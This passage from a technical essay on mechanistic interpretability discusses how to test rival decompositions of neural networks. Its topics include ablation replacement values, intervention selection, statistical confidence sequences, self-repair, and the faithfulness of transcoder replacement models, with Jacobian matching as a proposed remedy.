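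An instruction to ablate an attention head must also specify what replaces the head's output. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value to use as the replacement. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero arbitrary, since there is no reason to expect a component at zero to be in a neutral state. The usual alternatives are the component's mean over a set of prompts, its value on a different prompt (resampling), and the constant that does the least harm to the model's predictions (optimal ablation).

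The choice of replacement values can change the result substantially. When *Through the Looking Glass* kept only a circuit and replaced everything else, the model kept its original prediction in 33% of cases with zeros but in only 3% with resampled values. The zeros also removed components that push against the answer, which made the circuit look better than it was.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a similar disagreement about a group of 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B. The model's task was to pick the right capital city from two options. Yavuz ranked neurons in two layers by the effect of setting them to zero, chose 12, and measured the margin (the logit of the right option minus the logit of the wrong one) for all 4,096 subsets of the group.

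Setting all 12 neurons to zero lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. The effects of zeroing each neuron alone added up almost exactly to the effect of zeroing the group, and zeroing the same group lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions. By the usual standards this is good evidence that the neurons matter, but replacing their values with values from other questions about capitals, or with their mean, changed the margin by about 0%.

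This is because the neurons hardly vary. Their typical activation was about 2.5, and they typically differed from their average on other questions by only 0.12. Zero ablation therefore changed them about 20 times as much as resampling did. The model relies on the nearly constant signal they supply, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carry information specific to Paris or Stockholm.

Yavuz didn't compare two decompositions, but suppose that in one, these neurons store which city is the answer, and in another, they supply a constant. Both predict a large drop under zero ablation, so that experiment can't distinguish them. Under resampling, the storage account predicts a large drop and the constant account predicts almost none. A researcher who wrote only "ablate the 12 neurons" could therefore report either agreement or conflict, depending on which ablation they ran.

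Zero ablation and resampling don't always disagree. Yavuz also tested Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B on questions that take two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. For groups that Yavuz selected by zero ablation in Qwen3-1.7B, zeros lowered the margin by 1.31 times its original size and values from other questions lowered it by 1.37 times. (A drop of more than 1 means that the model now prefers the intermediate answer.)

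Yavuz selected other groups of 12 neurons by patching in activations from the first-step question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" Patching these groups made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while patching random neurons never did. In 17 of those 28, two subsets with no neurons in common could each produce this effect alone. As in the earlier XOR example, two decompositions could therefore identify entirely different neurons and both pass their own patching tests. The study used at most 11 questions per model in this part and intervened only at the last token, and Yavuz describes its results as pilot-scale estimates.

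The right ablation value depends on the claim being tested. According to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), calling a part irrelevant implies that a researcher can replace it with any value it takes on ordinary text. Replacing it with its mean is a weaker test, because the mean is only one value. To test a claim that a part supplies a constant, a researcher has to remove the constant.

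Even a statistically significant result can depend on the choice of replacement values. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits extracted for one band of word frequencies did slightly better on words from that band. This advantage was significant in all five models with resampled values, but in none with mean values. It disappeared with zeros, though zero ablation also reduced the larger models' accuracy to almost nothing, which left little to compare.

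### Finding interventions on which the two sides differ

Random interventions are often a poor test because both sides predict roughly the same small effect. Olofsson, Hebing and colleagues (2018), in *GPdoemd*, describe how statisticians deal with the same problem when they choose between models of a chemical or biological process. Hunter and Reiner proposed in 1965 that the next experiment should be the one on which the rival predictions differ most. Box and Hill objected in 1967 that this ignores how reliable the predictions are. Later criteria divide the difference by the uncertainty. For two decompositions and a single output, a simple version is

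$$s(i) = \frac{\big(P_{D_1}(i) - P_{D_2}(i)\big)^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the typical errors of the two sides. Suppose they predict drops of 3 and 1 for one ablation, with typical errors of 1.5 each. The score is $4/4.5$, or about 0.9. For another ablation they predict 0.8 and 0.2, with typical errors of 0.1 each, and the score is $0.36/0.02 = 18$. The second ablation is the far better test, even though the raw difference is smaller. To estimate the errors, a researcher can run some interventions beforehand and leave them out of the test itself.

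Vision researchers have used the same idea to compare neural networks as models of human sight. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) compared nine networks that recognize handwritten digits. The networks mostly agree on ordinary images, so those images can't show which network classifies digits as people do. Golan and colleagues instead started from random noise and adjusted each image until one network confidently classified it as, say, a 7 and another as a 3. They showed 30 people 720 of these images, along with 100 ordinary ones.

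When two networks classify an image differently, at least one must mispredict people's answers, and sometimes both did. Pairs of networks that had only learned to map images to labels often assigned different digits to patterns that looked meaningless to people. A network that models what each digit looks like matched human judgments best.

*Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) tested how well six networks of the same architecture matched people's judgments of how similar two faces are. One network matched people significantly better than the other five on faces selected to make the networks disagree, but not on faces selected randomly or systematically.

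In a test of decompositions, the search would cover interventions as well as prompts, and the original model would replace the human judges. This takes less effort than a search using human subjects, since the researcher can compute both predictions for thousands of candidates before running any of them. But an unrestricted search may favour interventions that put the network in unnatural states, so the researcher has to limit the family of allowed interventions beforehand.

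### How many prompts are enough

Suppose $D_1$ predicts that an ablation will lower a logit by 0.8 on average, and $D_2$ predicts 0.2. A researcher runs the ablation on 100 prompts and finds a mean drop of 0.75, with a standard deviation of 1 across prompts.

The standard error of the mean is $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$. The result is half a standard error from $D_1$'s prediction and 5.5 from $D_2$'s. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.55 to 0.95. With only 10 prompts, it would run from 0.13 to 1.37 and include both predictions.

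If each side states an error bound of 0.25, the tolerance is 0.5 and the two predictions conflict. A side is right if the whole interval lies within 0.25 of its prediction, and wrong if the whole interval lies outside that range. Otherwise the result is undecided and the researcher needs more prompts. The table varies the predictions to show the possible results.

| Result | $D_1$ predicts | $D_2$ predicts | Interval for the actual drop |
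|---|---|---|---|
| One right | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.55 to 0.95 |
| Both right | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.55 to 0.95 |
| Both wrong | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.55 to 0.95 |
| One silent | 0.8 | none | 0.55 to 0.95 |
| Undecided (10 prompts) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.13 to 1.37 |

Two predictions conflict when they differ by more than the sum of their error bounds, so they can't both be right within those bounds. A very large error bound would make a decomposition harder to prove wrong, but its predictions would then rarely conflict with any others. The test should also count the interventions for which a decomposition makes no prediction, because otherwise it could get a perfect record by predicting only the easy cases.

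It helps to look for large disagreements because the number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between the predictions. If the predictions had been 0.8 and 0.7, a test with the same power would need 36 times as many prompts, or 3,600.

The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent. If the 100 prompts come from 10 templates and the drop depends only on the template, there are only 10 independent observations. $D_2$'s prediction is then about 1.7 standard errors away, which isn't convincing.

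Numerical precision can also matter. When Yavuz repeated some measurements with a different batch size in a low-precision number format, the results differed by up to 0.5 logits. An error bound smaller than such noise is meaningless for a single measurement.

A decomposition can predict the average effect well but individual prompts poorly. The network is deterministic, so the standard deviation of 1 reflects real differences between prompts. If $D_1$ predicts 0.8 for every prompt, its typical (root-mean-square) error on a single prompt is about 1.0, compared with 1.25 for predicting no effect. $D_1$ is therefore very accurate on the average but only slightly better than "no effect" on individual prompts. If the decomposition is supposed to explain particular answers, the test should report prompt-by-prompt errors.

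Predicting "no effect" is often a hard baseline to beat, since many parts of a large network do little on any given prompt. Two other useful baselines are predicting the average effect of all the interventions and shuffling which effect goes with which intervention. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) trained a predictor on the effects of some interventions on a small synthetic network and tested it on others. Its mean error was 0.0138, compared with 0.0740 when Tomaszewski shuffled the effects among the interventions in the training data. A decomposition that predicts no better than its shuffled version has probably captured only the usual size of the effects.

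### Stopping early and changing the sample

Researchers look at results as they come in, and may stop once the answer seems clear or run more interventions of a kind that has started to fail. Both habits invalidate an ordinary 95% interval, which is valid only for one look at a sample size fixed in advance. Someone who checks after every ten prompts has many opportunities to be misled by chance.

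Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, solves the first problem with a confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true average at once with at least 95% probability. A researcher can then look at any time and stop for any reason. For scores between 0 and 1, the simplest version has the half-width

$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

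Here $\delta$ is the total chance of error, such as 0.05, and $\delta_n$ is the share allotted to sample size $n$. The shares shrink fast enough that they add up to $\delta$ even if the test never ends. After 100 runs the half-width is 0.26. It would be 0.14 if the results were checked only once, at a planned 100 runs, so being able to check at any time nearly doubles the width.

A more efficient version works like a series of bets. For each possible value of the average, an imaginary gambler bets against it at odds that would be fair if that value were correct. If it is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20, so the method rejects any value for which this happens. In a test of a 13-head circuit in GPT-2 Small, this version needed 102 samples to establish that restoring the circuit recovers at least 90% of the model's behaviour, while the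 simple version needed 1,875.

To compare two explanations, Asiaee runs both on the same inputs and interventions and applies the method to the difference between their scores. The researcher can stop once the interval for that difference excludes zero. The scores need fixed limits, which logits don't have, so in the proposed test one could cap each side's error at 2 logits and divide by 2.

If the mix of interventions changes partway through the test, the measured failure rate needs a correction. Suppose 90% of the family consists of single ablations and 10% of joint ablations, and a decomposition fails on every joint ablation and no others. Its true failure rate is 10%. A researcher who notices the failures might draw half the remaining runs from the original mix and make the other half joint ablations. Joint ablations then make up 55% of the new runs, so the raw failure rate in those runs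 is also 55%.

Asiaee's method weights each run by its probability in the original mix divided by its probability in the new mix. A joint ablation gets a weight of $0.10/0.55 \approx 0.18$, and a single ablation gets $0.90/0.45 = 2$. The weighted failure rate is $0.55 \times 0.18 \approx 0.10$, the correct value. Drawing some runs from the original mix caps the weights, which the confidence sequence requires. The researcher must also choose each new mix before seeing the result of the run it applies to.

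This makes adaptive sampling valid, but not necessarily faster. In Asiaee's experiments on a small image classifier, showing that a poor explanation was poor took a median of 88 random samples, or 118 when the sampling followed past failures. Confirming that a good explanation was good took 1,217 random samples or 3,800 adaptive ones. Each kind had only five runs, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Tomaszewski also found that a rule for choosing informative interventions did no better than random choice. Neither experiment selected interventions by how much two sets of predictions disagreed, which is a much more direct guide to which interventions will separate them.

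A sample of interventions selected for disagreement shows which decomposition is wrong where the two disagree, but not how accurate either is over the whole family of interventions. Measuring that requires a random sample or the weights. Accuracy also depends heavily on the choice of family. One of Asiaee's compressed networks matched the original 99% of the time when each internal unit had a 10% chance of being swapped with its value from another image, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%.

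### What existing benchmarks measure

The closest existing standard is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025, *MIB*), which compares methods on shared tasks and models. One of its two tracks scores methods for finding circuits. It keeps circuits of several sizes, replaces values in the rest of the model with those from a contrasting prompt, and measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains. The two main scores average this over circuit sizes. One measures how well the circuits perform the task, and the other, the circuit-model distance, measures how far their behavior is from the full model's.

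The other track tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable, such as the carried 1 in addition. It scores methods by the interchange-intervention accuracy described earlier. Mueller and colleagues found that a method trained directly to locate the variable did best, while sparse autoencoder features did no better than neurons.

MIB covers some of the preparation for a head-to-head test by fixing the prompts, the contrasting inputs and the output measure, and by keeping a private test set. But it scores each method separately, and two methods with equal scores can still make different predictions. For example, if two decompositions each correctly predict the model's yes-or-no answer under 90 of 100 interventions, they never disagree if they fail on the same 10, but disagree on 20 if their failures don't overlap.

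*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a follow-up competition that used the same scores. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, three of the submitted methods had a circuit-model distance of 0.02, where 0 is perfect. This score does not show whether the three methods found the same circuit or would predict the same effect of removing a given head.

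One part of MIB comes close to a head-to-head test. For multiple-choice questions, Mueller and colleagues propose that the model first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. Suppose the original question has options A to D with answer D, and a contrasting question has options Q to T with answer R. A researcher patches features from the contrasting question into the model's run on the original. If those features carry the position, the model should answer B, the second option in the original question. If they carry the letter, it should answer R.

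Mueller and colleagues use such pairs to locate two variables within one account of the model. The same pairs would work for testing two rival accounts of the same features, one of which labels them "position" and the other "letter". A question that changes only the position and keeps the letters A to D would not distinguish the accounts, because both would predict the same answer.

### When another part takes over

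Even a well-chosen ablation can mislead if a backup takes over, as in the earlier genetics example. Researchers call this self-repair. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a well-known case from indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, where three attention heads called name movers help write the right name to the output. Ablating all three changes the margin between the names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. Ablating the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

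Suppose $D_1$ attributes most of the margin to the name movers and predicts a drop of 2 when they are ablated, while $D_2$ treats them as irrelevant and predicts no drop. The actual change of 0.28 is much closer to $D_2$'s prediction, even though $D_2$ is wrong about what the heads do in the intact model. The result still counts against $D_1$ if its supporters offered it as a complete account, because such an account would include the backups. If $D_2$ also treats the backups as irrelevant, ablating them together with the name movers would count heavily against $D_2$.

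$D_1$'s supporters may have meant only that the name movers produce the margin in the normal model. That is a prediction about a different intervention, in which the researcher ablates the name movers and holds the backups at their normal outputs. Gong and colleagues ran a version of this intervention with heads that their method had identified as backups, and the margin fell sharply. Both interventions are legitimate, but each side has to say beforehand which one its prediction is about.

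Choosing which joint ablations to include is hard. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant part in every measurement of one part at a time in the intact model. They therefore measure each part's ablation effect twice, once with the main parts present and once with them removed, and rank parts by how much the effect grows. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this ranking scored 0.94 at picking out the eight known backups, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. A head-to-head test can use the ranking to choose a short list of joint ablations instead of trying every combination.

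### The Duhem problem

Self-repair is one of several explanations the losing side can offer for a failed prediction. This illustrates the earlier point, made by the physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem in the early twentieth century, that researchers can rarely test a hypothesis alone. His best-known example was Foucault's finding that light travels more slowly in water than in air. Many took this to refute the theory that light consists of particles, but Duhem argued that it refuted only the whole set of assumptions from which Newton's followers had derived a higher speed in water. Someone could keep the particle theory and change another assumption.

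In the invented example, $D_2$ predicted a drop of 0.2 and the result was 0.75. Its supporters could say that the features are right but the translation rule wrongly discarded the remainder. They could also blame the measure. Suppose an ablation lowers the logit difference between two names from 6 to 4, a large effect. The probability of the right name (counting only those two) falls only from 99.8% to 98.2%, so a side that predicted "almost no effect" could call itself right by switching from logits to probabilities. In a real case, Asiaee found that two measures gave different fidelities for the same explanation under severe interventions, 0.67 and 0.58, and the confidence intervals didn't overlap.

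Fixing the rule and the measure in advance prevents the losing side from changing the rule afterward and counting the old result as a success. It doesn't solve Duhem's problem, because a prediction may still fail when the features are good but the rule is bad.

Some excuses for a failed prediction are also less convincing when two decompositions are compared than when one is tested alone, because both are tested on the same model and prompts with the same measure. If $D_2$'s supporters say that the measure is faulty, they also have to explain why $D_1$'s predictions of it were so accurate. They can blame their own translation rule more easily, because $D_1$ uses a different one. Experimenters can address this by naming two or three reasonable rules for each decomposition beforehand and running the comparison under all of them. If $D_2$ loses under every rule, the fault is more likely to be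 in its features than in the translation.

Sometimes a plan proves unworkable and has to change. Yavuz originally planned to count a group of neurons as effective if it removed half the margin, but none of the 4,096 subsets in the first experiment did. Yavuz switched to thresholds relative to the full group's effect, reported the original result as well, and listed this and later changes in an appendix. One later change, from "at least" to "more than" in the definition of a changed answer, reduced the number of Qwen3-1.7B questions with separate sufficient subsets from four to three. Such a list lets readers see which conclusions depend on decisions made after the data came in.

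## Predictions taken from a replacement model

When a decomposition's prediction fails, the error may come from the network used to produce the prediction, as well as from the features or the translation rule. A large decomposition has millions of features, too many to work out the effect of an ablation by hand. Researchers therefore often run the ablation in a replacement model, a copy of the network with learned substitutes for some of its parts. The result predicts the original model's behavior well only if the copy and the original respond to the ablation in the same way.

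### Replacing every MLP

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built replacement models for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by Anthropic. They used cross-layer transcoders. The features at layer $\ell$ read the residual stream $x^\ell$, and the transcoder predicts the output of that layer's MLP from the features of the same layer and all earlier ones:

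$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets any strength below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training minimizes the squared difference between $\hat y^\ell$ and the real MLP output $y^\ell$, summed over layers, plus a penalty for active features. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active on each token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features and an error of 21.7%.

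The full replacement model runs the original network but substitutes $\hat y^\ell$ for the MLP output at every layer. The attention layers work as usual. A small error at one layer changes the input to the next, and the transcoder was trained only on activations from the original model, so its inputs may resemble the training data less and less in later layers.

With the 10-million-feature transcoder, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the research model's on about 50% of prompts. The test used only tokens that the research model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the figure doesn't estimate agreement on ordinary text. Agreement varies a lot between studies. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters on prompts from its own tasks.

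Errors also accumulate in networks that handle images. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), accuracy stayed close to the original model's when transcoders replaced only late layers, but fell when they replaced every layer at every position. In *DifFRACT* (2026), transcoders replaced 32 MLPs in an image generator. The resulting images kept the overall composition of the originals, and their errors were mostly in the fine details.

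Reconstructing MLP outputs more accurately doesn't always make a replacement model behave more like the original. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active neurons in each MLP of Gemma 3 4B and trained a linear map to correct the result. This reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately than transcoders did, but kept the model's next-token probabilities closer to the original's. Some of what transcoders capture apparently makes little difference to what the model does.

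### An exact copy on one prompt

Because the full replacement model is often wrong, Ameisen and colleagues mostly study a local replacement model, which they build separately for each prompt. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the researcher first runs the original model on the prompt and stores its attention patterns, the numbers that determine how much each position draws on each earlier one. The researcher also stores the normalisation denominators, by which the model divides its vectors to control their size. The local replacement model uses these stored values whatever else changes inside it. Finally, the researcher adds an error term to each layer, equal to the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction.

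With the attention patterns and denominators frozen, the only nonlinear steps left are the features' thresholds, so a researcher can calculate exactly how much each active feature contributes to each later one and draw the result as an attribution graph. Adding the error terms makes every activation and output in the copy match the original model's on that prompt.

This match is no evidence that the copy works in the same way. As Shi and colleagues point out, it is exact because the error terms absorb whatever the transcoders miss. For one MLP with input $x_0$ on the prompt, the output of the local copy at any input $x$ is

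$$\tilde y(x) = \hat y(x) + \big[\,y(x_0) - \hat y(x_0)\,\big]$$

At $x = x_0$ the two $\hat y$ terms cancel, leaving $y(x_0)$ for any function $\hat y$. If an intervention changes the input by $\delta$, the error term stays the same, so the predicted change is $\hat y(x_0 + \delta) - \hat y(x_0)$. This change depends only on the transcoder, and the exact match at $x_0$ does not constrain it.

The table shows three substitutes for an imaginary MLP with one input and one output. The MLP outputs 5 when its input is 2, and 7 when an intervention raises the input to 3.

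| Substitute | Its own output at 2 | Error term | Local copy at 2 | Its own output at 3 | Local copy at 3 | Predicted change (actual: 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 2.2 |
| B | 4.9 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 0.1 |
| No features | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 |

All three copies are exact on the prompt. Substitute B has the smallest error term, but its prediction is almost as bad as that of a substitute with no features.

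Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it further away. This slightly overstates the local model's accuracy, because a first-order Taylor approximation also matches the function's slope at that point, whereas the error terms correct only the value. If the transcoder has the wrong slope, the local model will mispredict the effects of even very small interventions.

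The frozen parts also limit what the copy can predict. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats the word "Aunt". Language models predict "Sally" because some attention heads attend to the word that followed "Aunt" before. The attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku on such a prompt showed that the earlier "Sally" promoted the later one, but not why the model attended to it. If a researcher changed the first "Aunt" to "Uncle" inside the network, the original model might stop attending to "Sally", but the local copy would attend to it exactly as before. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) likewise notes that with frozen attention, the direct effects in a graph are exact but leave out a feature's influence on the attention patterns.

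Ameisen and colleagues deal with this by freezing the attention patterns in the original model too when they test a prediction. That makes the comparison fair, but the intervention now both changes the feature and holds the attention patterns fixed. The local copy does not predict what happens when attention can respond. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has since extended the method by replacing attention with interpretable parts as well. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* calls the results Complete Replacement Models.

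Error terms cause a similar gap because nothing inside the copy can change them. In one graph for the research model, about 61% of the influence on the output started from the prompt tokens, compared with 37% for a version with a separate transcoder at each layer. For a malware request disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters, nearly everything at the scrambled words was an error term. If a researcher intervened on one of those words, the copy would miss most of the consequences.

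### Checking predictions in the original model

Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by changing features in the original model. This method can double-count some effects of cross-layer features. Suppose a feature writes to the MLP outputs of layers 2 and 3. Some of what it writes at layer 3 may represent an effect of layer 2's output in the original network. Adding both contributions during a normal run would then include that effect twice.

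Their solution, constrained patching, calculates the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers beforehand and holds them at those values. After the last layer in the range, the network runs freely, apart from the frozen attention patterns. Effects within the range don't build on each other, so the choice of range can change the result. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several ranges and reported the one with the largest effect. This is reasonable in a search for a mechanism, but in a test between two decompositions, both sides would have to choose the range before the run.

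Ameisen and colleagues also often had to push features to negative values, because setting them to zero had too little effect. In one experiment with the sum $36 + 59$, they reversed the sign of the features for the 6, and Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the new ones digit is what $9 + 9$ would give. By the same logic, reversing the features for the 9 should give an answer ending in 2, since $6 + 6 = 12$, but Haiku answered 91. They warn against reading too much into the digits. The graph correctly predicted that the ones digit would change and the tens digit would not, but many rival decompositions would predict that too.

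For a broader test, they ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts in the research model. They compared each feature's influence on later features, according to the graph, with the measured effect of the ablation on them. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, was 0.72, so the graphs are fairly good at ranking effects by size. But the criterion for conflict needs the actual sizes, and this correlation would have been the same if every predicted effect were ten times too large. It also ignored whether an effect was positive or negative.

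Another test did compare the sizes and directions of effects. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model, then measured how far the two diverged at each later layer. One layer after the change, the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual effects was about 0.8, and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. If the error is a fraction of the actual effect's squared length, a prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 can't have an error below $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, even with the best possible length. So the predicted effect was about the right size, and most of the error came from its direction.

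The errors then grew with each layer. The predicted directions became gradually less accurate, while the predicted sizes went badly wrong, more so with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation denominators are the cause. This is plausible, because a large change in the original model also raises the denominator, which dampens the change, while the replacement model's denominator stays fixed. Separate transcoders for each layer did no better overall. Their directions were about as accurate, and their sizes were more accurate after one layer, but with the largest dictionaries their errors then accumulated slightly faster.

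These results seem much worse than the successful experiments on acronyms, sports and sums, probably partly because those experiments changed whole groups of features and checked only whether other groups went up or down. A prediction can pass that check and still be too rough to tell two decompositions apart.

Some of the successes were also nearly guaranteed. Suppose feature A writes the vector $(1, 2)$ to the residual stream and feature B's encoder measures the stream along $(3, 1)$. Removing A at strength 1 lowers B's input by $3 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 2 = 5$, if nothing in between responds. The same arithmetic produces the graph's arrow from A to B. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that with frozen attention, experiments are "nearly forced" to confirm such direct connections. The real test is whether features further downstream and the final output respond as predicted. Experiments could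 confirm every direct connection in each of two rival dictionaries, so a test comparing the dictionaries shouldn't count those results.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, the philosophers Šekrst and Geld (2026) discuss an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When researchers replaced the features for Texas with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". Šekrst and Geld accept this as evidence about the original model, because a misleading replacement model would tend to predict effects that don't appear. But they think measuring the effect in the original model reduces the dependence on the replacement model without removing it, since the features still belong to the transcoder.

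That remaining dependence is another reason to take interventions from both decompositions, because researchers who edit only the transcoder's features may never try the edit that would expose its mistakes.

### A feature for one repeated input

Olah's note on mechanistic faithfulness uses a small example to show how a transcoder can fit its data and still predict the wrong effects of interventions. Olah traces the problem to the switch from sparse autoencoders to transcoders in 2024. If an autoencoder's features explain the activations, they are a valid description of them, even if the network's computation is hard to follow in terms of those features. A transcoder models the computation itself, and it can have clear features and low error while computing the output differently from the network.

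Olah's example is a network that takes the absolute value of each entry in a list. It uses two neurons per entry:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i) = |x_i|$$

The ReLU function sets negative numbers to zero. The training data were lists in which each entry was either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these lists learned the network's own neurons almost exactly.

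Olah then made one particular list $p$, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, appear over and over in the data. When it made up 5% of the examples, the transcoder learned an additional feature of the form

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

This datapoint feature turns on for inputs close to $p$ and writes $p$ to the output. The original network treats $p$ like any other list, so the transcoder has memorized something that the network didn't. It does so because training rewards sparsity, and the datapoint feature handles $p$ with one active feature, while the network's own method needs three. Both the repetition of $p$ and the pressure for sparsity are necessary, and Olah found that their product determined whether the feature formed.

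A simplified version, which isn't in the note, shows the consequences for interventions. It has only the first three entries, with $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, and the datapoint feature is its only feature. (In a trained transcoder, at inputs away from $p$, other features would turn on and correct some of the errors.) At $p = (1, 1, 1)$, the feature's strength is $3 - 2 = 1$, so it writes $(1, 1, 1)$, which is also the true absolute value.

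| Input | Original network | Datapoint feature |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |
| (0.5, 1, 1) | (0.5, 1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |

Lowering the first input should affect only the first output. With the datapoint feature, all three outputs fall together, because they all depend on that feature's strength. An error term wouldn't correct this, because the reconstruction at $p$ is perfect and the term would be zero. At a tolerance of 0.05 on each output, an account based on this feature conflicts with one based on the network's own neurons once the first input falls to 0.9. At a tolerance of 0.2, the accounts don't conflict at 0.9, but they do once the input falls to 0.5.

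The Jacobian captures the difference in a single matrix. Each entry gives the rate at which one output changes when one input changes. At $p$, the two Jacobians are

$$J_{\text{network}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{feature}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying either matrix by a small change to the input gives the resulting change to the output. For $(-0.1, 0, 0)$, the first gives $(-0.1, 0, 0)$ and the second $(-0.1, -0.1, -0.1)$, as in the table. The Jacobian therefore determines every prediction about very small interventions on the layer's input. In this example, the two matrices give different results for every small change other than zero.

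### Training for the right slopes

Olah's proposed remedy is Jacobian matching, which penalizes the transcoder during training for differences between its Jacobian and the original layer's:

$$\big\| J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \big\|_F^2$$

The subscript $F$ means that the penalty adds up the squares of all the entries. For the matrices above it is 6, because six entries differ by 1. Calculating whole Jacobians for a large layer would take a lot of computation, so Olah multiplies both Jacobians by a random vector $v$ and uses the squared difference between the results. On average this gives the same penalty, up to a constant factor. In the example, if each entry of $v$ is 1 or −1, two of the eight possible vectors give 12 and the other six give 4, so the average is again 6.

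Each random vector is in effect a tiny steering experiment, and the transcoder learns to predict its result, so it is trained directly on the kind of prediction that the criterion uses. In the toy network, Jacobian matching removed the datapoint feature, though the features for the three affected inputs remained slightly rotated from the network's own.

A transcoder can get around its sparsity penalty by learning features that are barely active but very steep. For example, $\text{ReLU}(10x - 9.9)$ is only 0.1 at $x = 1$, so it adds little to the penalty, but it adds 10 to the slope. Olah compares this to gradient masking, which makes models seem to resist adversarial attacks. The note used a sparsity penalty that reduces the advantage of such features.

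A perfect match between the Jacobians may not be desirable either. Networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons, so each feature is spread over several neurons that also serve other features. If one active feature is spread over ten neurons, Olah expects the Jacobian to show one large effect from that feature and nine small ones from whatever else those neurons represent. A transcoder that matched all ten effects would copy the interference as well as the mechanism. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a similarity of only about 0.3 between the Jacobians of one transcoder and its MLP, which is far from a perfect match.

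Even perfect slopes guarantee good predictions only for small interventions near the training data. Suppose a network computes $y = |x|$ and all its training inputs are positive. The substitute $y = x$ then has the right output and slope on every training example. But if a researcher steers the input to −1, the network outputs 1 and the substitute outputs −1.

Olah asks readers to treat the note like preliminary results a colleague mentions at a lab meeting, and to have low confidence in all its claims. The toy example does show that unfaithful transcoders are possible, but the note doesn't measure how common datapoint features are in transcoders for language models.

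### When substitutes extrapolate differently

The substitute $y = x$ raises a problem for the criterion. Suppose two researchers train transcoders on the same positive data, and one gets $y = x$ while the other gets $y = |x|$. Both describe their feature as passing on the size of the input. Their predictions for an input of −1 differ by 2, which is a conflict at any reasonable tolerance. But the researchers don't disagree about the mechanism, and may never have thought about negative inputs. Their transcoders fit the data equally well but extrapolate differently.

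This confound isn't rare. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) tested simplified copies of networks on new kinds of input, such as programming languages that hadn't appeared in training. The copies behaved much like the originals on familiar data but matched them less closely on the new data, where they often performed worse. The confound can also arise with an ordinary prompt, because an intervention can give a transcoder an input unlike its training data.

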